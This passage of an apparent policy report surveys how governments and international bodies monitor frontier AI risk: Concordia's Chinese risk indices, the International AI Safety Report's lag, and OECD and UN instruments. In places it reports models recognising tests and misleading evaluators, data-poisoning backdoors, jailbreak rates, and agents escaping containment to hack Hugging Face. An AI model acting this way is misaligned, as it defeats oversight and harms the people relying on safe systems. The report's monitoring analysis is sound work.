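Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety, B scores 70 and 50, and C scores 60 and 60. Their risk scores are 8, 35 and 24. Model A is the most capable but by far the least risky. If its safety score fell to 60 and its capability stayed the same, its risk score would rise fourfold, to 32.

Concordia also identifies a "risk Pareto frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. In the example, A and B are on it, but C is not, because B is more capable and less safe than C. Being on the frontier therefore doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since A is there simply because it is the most capable. Most of the models Concordia found on it were reasoning models, which were much more capable than the others but about as safe.

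The table gives the main results of the first report. The second column shows how much the highest index on record rose in a year.

| Risk | Rise in highest index | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | Top score for exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 | Not measured separately here |
| Biological | 38% | Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols | In one test, 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests |
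| Chemical | 17% | Slight improvement | 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests |
| Loss of control | 50% | Not measured separately here | Four models scored above 80 for honesty; 30% of models scored below 50 |

Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities or intentions. It also tried 31 ways of getting around models' safeguards. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 on this test, and they had low risk in all four areas. The risk from DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose and then fell. The loss-of-control risk from xAI's Grok rose sharply, as did the biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan.

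Concordia's results are easier to check than AISI's because it used benchmarks that other researchers know and can run, though published questions can end up in training data. Concordia found open-weight models about as capable and as safe as closed models overall, except in biology, where they did worse. But a safety score based on refusals probably understates the risk from open-weight models, because a determined misuser can train the refusals away.

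On 29 May 2026, Concordia published its report on the first quarter, which found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July. In August, AI Safety in China announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

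The severalfold increases in the August figures are far larger than the 17% to 50% increases in the first report, but the two sets of figures may not be comparable, because a new version may use different tests or a different scale. As the simplified formula shows, an index can also multiply because safeguards got worse, even if capability barely changed. An official acting on the August figures would need to know whether weaker safeguards or greater capability caused the rise, since better safeguards would help with the first but might not be enough for the second.

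Concordia works with some of the organisations it has reason to monitor. It wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with staff of Z.AI, one of China's leading developers. Concordia discloses this cooperation, which can improve a company's safety practices. But working with a company creates a conflict of interest for any organisation that also rates its models. AISI's dependence on developers creates a similar conflict.

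### Who can make developers hand over information?

The CAC has the clearest monitoring power. Under Article 19 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, providers must cooperate when regulators inspect a service and explain, on request, where their training data came from, how much they used, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. Like the filing rules, this power does not cover models that a company only develops or uses internally. A similar gap may limit the EU's AI Office.

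The Ministry of State Security can use the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support intelligence work. It is not publicly known whether the ministry has used this law to examine frontier models.

CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have no comparable power over developers. The 15 coding models that CAICT tested were open-source, so it did not need anyone's permission to test them. Companies that sign CAICT's safety commitments may voluntarily share more with it, as developers do with AISI. Nothing published suggests that either body routinely tests frontier models before release.

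Framework 3.0 might eventually combine the power to demand information with the skill to test. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. In the same article, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, says that China urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards, which suggests that such testing is not yet common.

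Open-weight models pose a particular problem because they include so many of China's best models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China has no adequate way to assess these models' risks or track their spread. They propose a permanent centre where industry, safety experts and regulators would do both. The centre would not need any new power to obtain the models, so it could start work before most of the other reforms under discussion could take effect.

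### What reaches the leadership

Public records mainly show who had access to China's leaders, with little detail on what they were told about AI risk. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, at the World AI Conference, Zheng warned that AI could escape human control by repeatedly improving itself (AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*). There is no public transcript of the Politburo briefing, so it is unclear whether Zheng gave the same warning there. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in private meetings at the time of the conference.

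CnAISDA may matter more as a source of policy advice than as a monitoring body. One of its experts, Xue Lan, advises the State Council. Singer and colleagues note that academics in China often carry policy ideas to senior leaders. They saw signs of CnAISDA's influence in a speech by President Xi Jinping, but thought the government backed the group mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

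Official concern has grown since then. Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026, and in September the CAC drew attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology, according to AI Safety in China. Ten months earlier, CAICT had given loss of control a medium-low priority. The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July probably did more to raise concern than any Chinese test, given how closely framework 3.0 follows them.

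*People's Daily* and a newspaper belonging to the Xinhua news agency covered the first version of Concordia's platform, so its findings have at least reached state media. Officials may also see classified assessments or unpublished test results from CAICT and the laboratory, so the leadership could be much better informed than the public record suggests. Foreign governments cannot assume this, and neither can Chinese developers trying to guess which results would lead the state to intervene.

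## How current is the International AI Safety Report when it appears?

The International AI Safety Report reviews the science of frontier AI, with advice from experts nominated by some 30 governments, including Britain's and China's. Its two full editions each came out about two months after the writers stopped adding evidence, which is quick for a review with so many participants. The wait between editions is a bigger problem. The latest edition, published on 3 February 2026, uses evidence from before December 2025. By December 2026 that evidence was at least a year old, and no shorter update seems to have followed.

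### The mandate from Bletchley

The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed on the project in November 2023. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the report would review the latest research on what frontier models could do and what risks they posed, without producing new material or making policy recommendations. It had to appear before the next summit, and the full editions have followed the summit calendar since.

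The ban on recommendations probably makes the report easier for governments to support. Britain, China and the EU regulate AI very differently, but their experts can agree on how well models carry out cyberattacks without agreeing on a law. The ban also makes the scientists' independence less risky for ministers. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and agreed that the scientists would have full control over its content.

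Each government nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, as do the EU, the UN and the OECD. Some members are officials and others work in universities or companies. They advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings in their own countries, according to a notice on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. They do not write the report or vote on it. More than 30 writers produce the text, with the researchers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers of the 2026 edition.

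The secretariat consists of staff from AISI and from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Britain promised to provide it until the participating countries agreed on a long-term home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). AISI was still providing the secretariat when the 2026 edition came out.

### From planning to publication

The 2026 edition took about a year. Planning ran from February to July 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe what came next:

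1. The writers drafted sections, and outside specialists commented on the early drafts.
2. A combined draft went to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society.
3. The writers considered the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate.
4. The writers stopped adding evidence at the end of November 2025.
5. The report came out nine weeks later, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India.

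The reviewers included 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Developers could therefore comment on findings about their own products but not block them. The newest models in the report include Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released less than two weeks before the cut-off, so the writers were still adding evidence late in the process.

The first full edition had a similar schedule. The UK government had expected it by the end of 2024, but it appeared on 29 January 2025. In a note near the front of *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) explained that the writing had ended on 5 December 2024 and that OpenAI had since shared test results for a new model, o3. The results included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach until recently. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed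 its risks.

### Why the team added Key Updates

By October 2025, the team had concluded that a note at the front of the report was not enough. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued that no single annual report could capture the pace of change. Models that reason step by step were new when the first edition appeared, and nine months later millions of people used them every day. They also warned that people quickly get used to new abilities and then misjudge how fast AI is improving.

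They supported this with results from 2025:

- The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.
- The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25%.
- The share of known software flaws that leading models could exploit in one attempt rose from under 10% to almost 30%.

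The solution was the Key Update, a short interim publication on the areas that had changed most. The First Key Update came out on 15 October 2025 and the Second on 25 November.

The First Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), has about 20 pages of main text and covers capabilities and selected risks. It attributes the year's gains mostly to new training techniques and to giving models more computing power when they answer, and less to larger models. The best models solved over 60% of a set of real software problems but completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a realistic customer service simulation. The update also describes models that recognised they were in a test and misled the evaluators, though mostly in laboratory experiments.

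The Second Key Update covers safeguards and risk management. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies with a published frontier safety framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Safeguards were improving, but attackers given ten attempts still tricked a model with malicious instructions about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could give a model a hidden flaw. Researchers had also tried to make open-weight models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but training a model on fewer than 100 examples could reverse this.

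### The 2026 edition and the silence since

The full report that followed is 220 pages long and has 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report covers fewer subjects than the first edition because the writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier. New features include forecasts and four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

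The report's most important finding for governments that test models is that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

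The team does not appear to have published a Key Update since February. A page that the Australian government revised in June 2026 still lists only the two from 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025)). Both came out while the team was already preparing a full edition, and a press release at the time called the first a "bridge" to it. This may be why none has followed, and if so, updates may resume only when work on the third edition is well advanced.

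The organisers do not seem to have announced a date for the third edition either. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). If the third edition appears just before it, as the earlier editions did before their summits, the gap since the second will be more than 16 months, compared with 12 between the first two. The UN's new scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, published a preliminary report in July 2026 (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)), so governments have had some newer evidence in the meantime.

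### How old the evidence was

The table compares the age of the evidence in each edition. The last column includes some models released after an edition but before the next edition or update, because readers had nothing newer from the series until then.

| Edition | Latest evidence | Published | Publication lag | Next summit | Important models it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | Not stated | May 2024 | Unknown | Seoul, May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024); o1 (September 2024) |
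| First full edition | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 8 weeks | Paris, February 2025 | o3 (announced December 2024) and DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), except in Bengio's note |
| First Key Update | No stated cut-off; latest dated scores from August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 6 to 11 weeks | India, February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) |
| Second Key Update | No stated cut-off; chart of attacks covers models released up to July 2025 | 25 November 2025 | About 4 months for that chart | India, February 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both missing from the chart |
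| Second full edition | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 9 weeks | India, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025); Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026); Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |

The Key Updates were hardly more current on publication than the full editions. Their advantage was that they came out between full editions, when the most recent one was already nine or ten months old.

Some of the evidence in the report is also older than the cut-off. The 2026 edition cites a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in software. The First Key Update reported that result in October, so the result was at least three and a half months old when the full edition appeared.

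### What a delay costs

If a capability doubles every *d* months, a report whose evidence is *L* months old understates it by a factor of

2^(L/d)

When the evidence is six months old, a capability that doubles every eight months has grown by a factor of about 1.7 since the evidence was collected, and one that doubles every four months has grown by a factor of about 2.8. The next table also uses a doubling time of 4.7 months, which AISI estimated in May 2026 for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete.

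| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (2026 edition on publication) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 12 months (2026 edition in December 2026) | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 19 months (2026 edition at the Geneva summit) | 5.2 | 16 | 27 |

The faster columns better fit the figures that Bengio and colleagues cite. In one study, the length of software and research tasks that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August, which implies a doubling time of about 4.4 months.

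A reader could use the formula to update an old report, but the result may still be too low. The 2026 edition states that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Adjusting for evidence six months old, with METR's estimated doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, gives about 80 minutes for late May 2026. By then, AISI had found that Mythos Preview could complete all of AISI's cyber tasks of eight hours or more, although cyber and programming tasks are not directly comparable.

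The formula also does not apply to percentage scores, which cannot keep doubling. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models improved from about 75% to 85% in 2025. That is a relative increase of only 13%, but the share of wrong answers fell by 40%.

Going out of date is most serious when it affects one of the report's conclusions as well as a number. In October 2025 the First Key Update noted significant weaknesses in AI systems' ability to carry out a full cyberattack without human guidance. Six months later, Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network.

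The 2026 edition concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, which it defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins in July, and on 23 September *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that "escaped their individual containment" and launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own. The February conclusion may still be correct under its strict definition, since nothing public suggests the companies permanently lost control. But an official who had read only that edition would have had little reason to expect such incidents within months.

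### Speed and consensus

The British government modelled the report's principles on those of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments have less control over the AI report. They approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. For its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the IPCC stopped accepting new research on 31 January and published on 9 August, more than six months later. Governments cannot hold up the AI report in this way, because their nominees only give advice.

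The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a middle course for the UN's panel. An advisory council would aim to approve reports by consensus but could approve them, or change their wording, by a two-thirds majority. That would stop a single country from blocking a report, though voting on every amendment could still take a long time.

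The review by government nominees takes time, but it brings in knowledge from countries whose researchers write few of the leading papers. Governments also find it harder to dismiss the findings as foreign or partisan when their own nominees helped review them. The experts do not have to agree on everything, and the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), includes a section on differing views.

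A US Commerce Department official sat on the panel for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, but the panel list for the 2026 edition has no American nominee. The US government, which has the most influence over frontier developers, therefore has less of a stake in the findings. American researchers and companies still took part as writers and reviewers.

How much less review the Key Updates received than the full report is unclear. The first lists five people outside the team who commented and the second lists three, while the 2026 edition lists about 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and some 70 individuals. But the advisory panel also gave feedback on the updates, and the Australian government names four Australian organisations that contributed to the second. The updates probably saved more time by covering less than by reducing review. The First Key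 Update cites about 170 sources, roughly an eighth as many as the 2026 edition.

Bengio's note in the first full edition covered new developments sooner than either update did. It appeared less than six weeks after OpenAI announced o3, and it discussed DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released the same month as the note. But Bengio wrote it as chair, partly in the first person, so governments could not treat it as the view of the whole group.

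Publishing more often would keep the report more current than shortening its review would. If reports come out at regular intervals, the average age of the evidence in the latest report is the publication lag plus half the interval. For an annual report with a two-month lag, that is eight months. Halving the lag would reduce it to seven months, while publishing a second report each year, with the same lag and review, would reduce it to five. For a capability that doubles every 4.7 months, eight-month-old evidence is too low by a factor of about 3.3, and five-month-old evidence by a factor of about 2.1. A second report would take considerable extra work, but it would not have to cover everything.

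Translation can also cause a delay. The UK government put the first full edition online in English on 29 January 2025 and added summaries in other languages on 18 February, a week after the Paris summit ended.

### The limits of published research

The report can draw only on what others have published, however often it appears. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have incentives to keep important information secret. People who want governments to have more power over companies see this as a reason not to rely on such reviews. Much of what *The Closing Window* would require companies to report would never appear in a journal.

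The report relies on AI companies for much of its evidence. The First Key Update puts an asterisk beside any source that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors from such companies. All five sources for its account of how models could help someone build a biological weapon have an asterisk, as do all three for its claim that criminals and state-linked groups use AI models in hacking. The writers can compare companies' accounts with each other and with independent studies, but they cannot inspect a model or its records.

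Published evidence has the advantage that any government can check it. Kenya's nominee can read the same studies as Britain's, and a critic can dispute how the writers interpreted them. If the writers used confidential test results, most countries on the panel would have to take the findings on trust, and companies or security agencies might want a say in the wording.

National institutes could make the International AI Safety Report more current, without disclosing any secrets, by publishing their results before its cut-off. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025, a few weeks after the cut-off. If the writers kept strictly to that date, they could not use AISI's report, even though AISI was helping to run their secretariat.

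## What do the OECD, the United Nations and the network of AI institutes monitor?

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, monitors AI with four instruments. They cover what AI systems can do, what has gone wrong with them, what governments are doing about AI, and what companies say they do to manage its risks. The UN's scientific panel reviews published research for every member state, and an international network of AI institutes works on common methods for testing models. There is no public evidence that any of the three sees frontier models before release. Some of their findings are also old. For example, the OECD's ratings of AI capabilities still seem to describe the systems of November 2024. But most countries have no institute like AISI, so they depend on work like this.

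### Nine abilities, five levels

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators for comment on 3 June 2025. The indicators rate AI on nine human abilities, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers problems that computers solved long ago, and an AI at level 5 would match every aspect of the human ability.

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped build the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. On each scale, the experts looked for the highest level at which AI performed reliably. They could draw on decades of benchmarks for language and vision, but social interaction and creativity had few formal tests, so they relied more on their own judgement there. The table gives their ratings and reasons, from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*.

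| Ability | Level, November 2024 | What held AI back |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning; invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception; chatbots have no body or sense of identity |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models stayed close to existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble judging its own knowledge |
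| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Trouble with large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Needed controlled surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at tasks with several steps and at working with people |

The experts rated every ability at level 2 or 3, partly because they had based the lower levels on what AI could already do and the upper levels on what it could not yet do. The OECD accepts that many researchers may disagree with the ratings.

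Counting only reliable performance keeps the ratings steady but hides early signs of danger. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview first finished AISI's simulated network attack, it succeeded so rarely that it might not have earned a higher level on a scale like these.

### Problem solving in 2024 and 2026

A hospital rota can illustrate the problem-solving scale. At level 1, a program fills the rota from a formal list of constraints. At level 2, it can also work out how the situation might change, if someone describes the problem in a scheduler's technical terms. At level 3, it can work from a ward manager's ordinary email. At level 4, it can notice from staff messages that two nurses avoid each other, and plan for that. At level 5, it can also help resolve their quarrel and deal with its legal and medical consequences.

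The OECD rated AI at level 2 because traditional programs that follow explicit rules, such as logistics planners, beat people in narrow fields. Language models could understand a problem described in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but the OECD put them closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. The experts thought the preview of OpenAI's o1 was still too brittle for level 3, and they left the assessment of o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for the next edition.

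The rating now looks badly out of date. Level 3 includes mathematics and science word problems like those in standardised exams. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that the best models correctly answer about 95% of the doctoral-level questions in GPQA Diamond, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record against AISI's Zero Energy network is also hard to call brittle.

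Language models therefore probably belong at level 3 or higher. It is harder to judge whether they reach level 4, because that level also covers common sense, building rapport with people and learning from experience. Mathematics scores provide little evidence about these abilities.

The OECD planned to revise the levels at the beginning of 2026, but it does not appear to have done so. In June the page for its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project listed newer work but no new levels. In July the OECD still described the indicators as a beta, with the full version to follow. The ratings were about seven months old when they were published and 25 months old by December 2026. The evidence in the International AI Safety Report was about two months old when that report was published.

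*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, builds on this work by comparing AI's capability levels with the abilities that each occupation requires. The smaller the gap, the more exposed the occupation. For example, if a job needs problem solving at level 4 and AI is at level 2, the gap is two levels, and moving AI up to level 3 would halve it. If the measure still uses the 2024 levels, it probably understates how exposed many jobs are. This matters most for jobs with complex decisions, which the paper places among the least exposed.

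### From news stories to incidents

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor tracks events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or could plausibly have done so (hazards). Software collects news articles, groups those about the same event, and uses machine learning to identify incidents and hazards. It then sorts them by features such as industry, severity and type of harm. The software uses only the headline, summary and opening paragraphs of each article, so it can miss details near the end.

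This makes the monitor the OECD's fastest tool, and the OECD can run it without any company's consent. But its count depends on press coverage as well as harm. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harmful events every year, and newspapers report 5% of them in the first year and 10% in the second. The count would double from 50 to 100 even though the number of harmful events stayed the same.

The software can overcount if it counts a lawsuit filed a year after the original harm as a new event, or includes a story that later proves false. Undercounting is probably the bigger problem. A patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was wrong, and newspapers in many countries have few reporters to cover AI. The monitor also misses events inside companies until someone discloses them. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the monitor could not have included the attack before the press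 reported it.

Legal duties to report incidents, such as those in the EU, California and New York, can reveal events that never reach the news, but they cover a much narrower range of harms than the OECD's monitor. Officials could check the two against each other. If a serious event appears in the monitor but not in a regulator's files, the regulator can ask the company why it did not report it.

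### What countries and companies report about themselves

The OECD (2026) designed the OECD.AI Index to compare national AI capabilities and to track how far countries have carried out the OECD's AI Recommendation, a set of principles first adopted in 2019. The index combines existing data and new measures into composite scores, which can hide important differences. For example, a country that scores 80 for computing power and 40 for policy has the same average as one that scores 60 for both. The index may help a minister see where a country lags behind its neighbours, but it was not built to track what the newest models can do.

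The fourth instrument is a reporting framework for companies that develop advanced AI, which the OECD opened in February 2025. It is based on a code of conduct that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Companies volunteer to answer the same questions about how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the first to take part.

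The Hiroshima reports make companies easier to compare than the safety frameworks each company designs for itself, because every company answers the same questions. However, the OECD does not audit the answers, which mostly describe general practices. A company could truthfully write that it works with outside testers without mentioning the one model it withheld from them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies now give the AI Office more detailed documents about each model, but these are confidential, whereas anyone can read the Hiroshima reports.

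### The UN's scientific panel

According to the United Nations, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Members serve for three years as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. No country has more than two members, and the United States and China have two each. Yoshua Bengio leads the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

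The panel's job is to summarise existing research in an annual report, without recommending policies. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting, and can publish shorter briefs between reports. The resolution restricts the panel to non-military AI, so it does not cover lethal autonomous weapons or the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, about three months after the members first met. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the panel presented it to governments in Geneva five days later. The report's newest sources date from late May, about five weeks before publication. But the panel also relied for several points on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose evidence ended in November 2025.

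The panel has no privileged access to models, and it notes that even government experts mostly get the test data developers choose to share. Its main contribution is breadth, because it covers harms that would not show up in AISI's and CAISI's trend lines. For example, people speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers optimise models for only a small fraction of them. One system that translated into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text, so safety scores from English tests may overstate how safe a model is for much of the world.

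The briefs let the panel react to events. In the first, published on 21 September, the panel examined the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI had disclosed about two months earlier, in July. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

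The panel and the International AI Safety Report define "loss of control" differently. The panel uses the term for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The International AI Safety Report adds the condition that there is no clear way to regain control. An agent that ignored instructions for a weekend before engineers shut it down might meet the first definition but not the second. Governments that read both reports could therefore mistake a difference in definition for a disagreement about the facts.

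The second brief, from 22 November, is more about what countries can build than about frontier risk. Its advice, as summarised in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), is that countries can also adapt open-weight models or develop smaller systems for particular tasks. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

### Guterres's proposed framework

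The day after the second brief, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

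On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. He also called for common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The panel is well suited to providing shared evidence but not to verification, because it has no testing laboratory and no right to examine a model. Its secretariat also depends partly on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation. Independent oversight would need either another body or a much stronger mandate for this one.

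The panel also cannot assess military uses of AI, even though Guterres began his list of AI's threats to peace with its use in choosing targets and the danger of connecting it to nuclear command systems.

A one-year deadline would fall in November 2027. The panel's comprehensive report could inform the negotiations if it appears early enough that year. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to keep to that timetable.

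### How the institutes test together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science specialises in common methods of evaluation. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the new focus as strengthening the science behind evaluation.

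Small differences in method can greatly change a result. If one institute used AISI's usual token limit for cyber tasks and another used the higher limit that AISI tried in 2026, the time horizons they reported for the same model could differ sevenfold.

The first three joint exercises looked for problems of this kind:

- In November 2024, members tested one model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published lessons about procedure and left the model's scores in the background.
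- In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise on testing in different languages, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The strength of safeguards varied between languages, and so did the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers.
- In July 2025, the network published tests of AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

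The second exercise shows that a language model that grades answers well in English may miss harmful answers in another language, such as Swahili, so an institute that uses one should have people check a sample of its grades. The AI Security Institute names nine participants in the third exercise, including Kenya and the European Commission, but not the United States, where most leading developers are based.

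In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance based on some of its experience. The guidance starts with how to define an evaluation's purpose and choose suitable tests. A new institute could use it to avoid mistakes that older ones have made.

### Early warning or comparable figures?

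None of these bodies works close to the frontier, though some are much more up to date than others.

| Instrument or body | Does it see unreleased models? | How often does it update? | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Capability Indicators | No | No revision found since November 2024 | Education and labour ministries |
| OECD incidents monitor | No | Continuously, from the news | Officials, researchers and the public |
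| OECD.AI Index | Does not assess individual models | First published in February 2026 | National governments |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Only through companies' own accounts | When companies file | Governments and customers |
| UN scientific panel | No | Annual report, with briefs in between | All UN members |
| Network of AI institutes | No sign of it in joint tests, though some members do separately | Occasional exercises and guidance | Testers in member institutes |

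No government has to act on any of this work. The UN panel's findings are the most likely to be heard by governments because the panel presents its report to them in person.

These bodies should be judged on how well they help governments plan, as well as on how well they warn of danger. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* compares the Capability Indicators with PISA, the tests of 15-year-olds that the OECD has run for 25 years. Education ministries use PISA to compare themselves with other countries and to plan changes that take years, rather than for warnings of an imminent crisis. AI's effect on schools and jobs needs similar planning, and for that a minister may learn more from a plain description of what AI can do than from a score on a cyber benchmark.

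The UN panel writes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Without shared figures, their officials would have to rely on AI companies or on the agencies of a few powerful states. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions about governing AI.

This argument works well for the UN panel and the network but is less convincing for the Capability Indicators. PISA is useful mainly because the OECD repeats it, and a single set of ratings cannot show how fast AI is improving. A country that plans its schools around the 2024 levels may prepare students for the wrong jobs. The OECD also planned to launch a monthly survey of experts in 2026, covering abilities that public benchmarks do not measure. The survey could give every country recent figures without requiring access to unreleased models.

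## What do governments still not see inside the companies?

Companies use their strongest models before anyone else can, and increasingly use them to build the next ones. Governments see little of this. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, New York will from January 2027, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for some information around the time of release. None of them requires companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. The best public evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's published report.

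### What a test at release misses

On 15 July 2026, Anthropic had not released its most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the next month, calls it "Model 2" and assesses it alongside Mythos 5, which was slightly less capable overall. An institute that tests models shortly before launch might never examine a model like this, because the company may never launch it.

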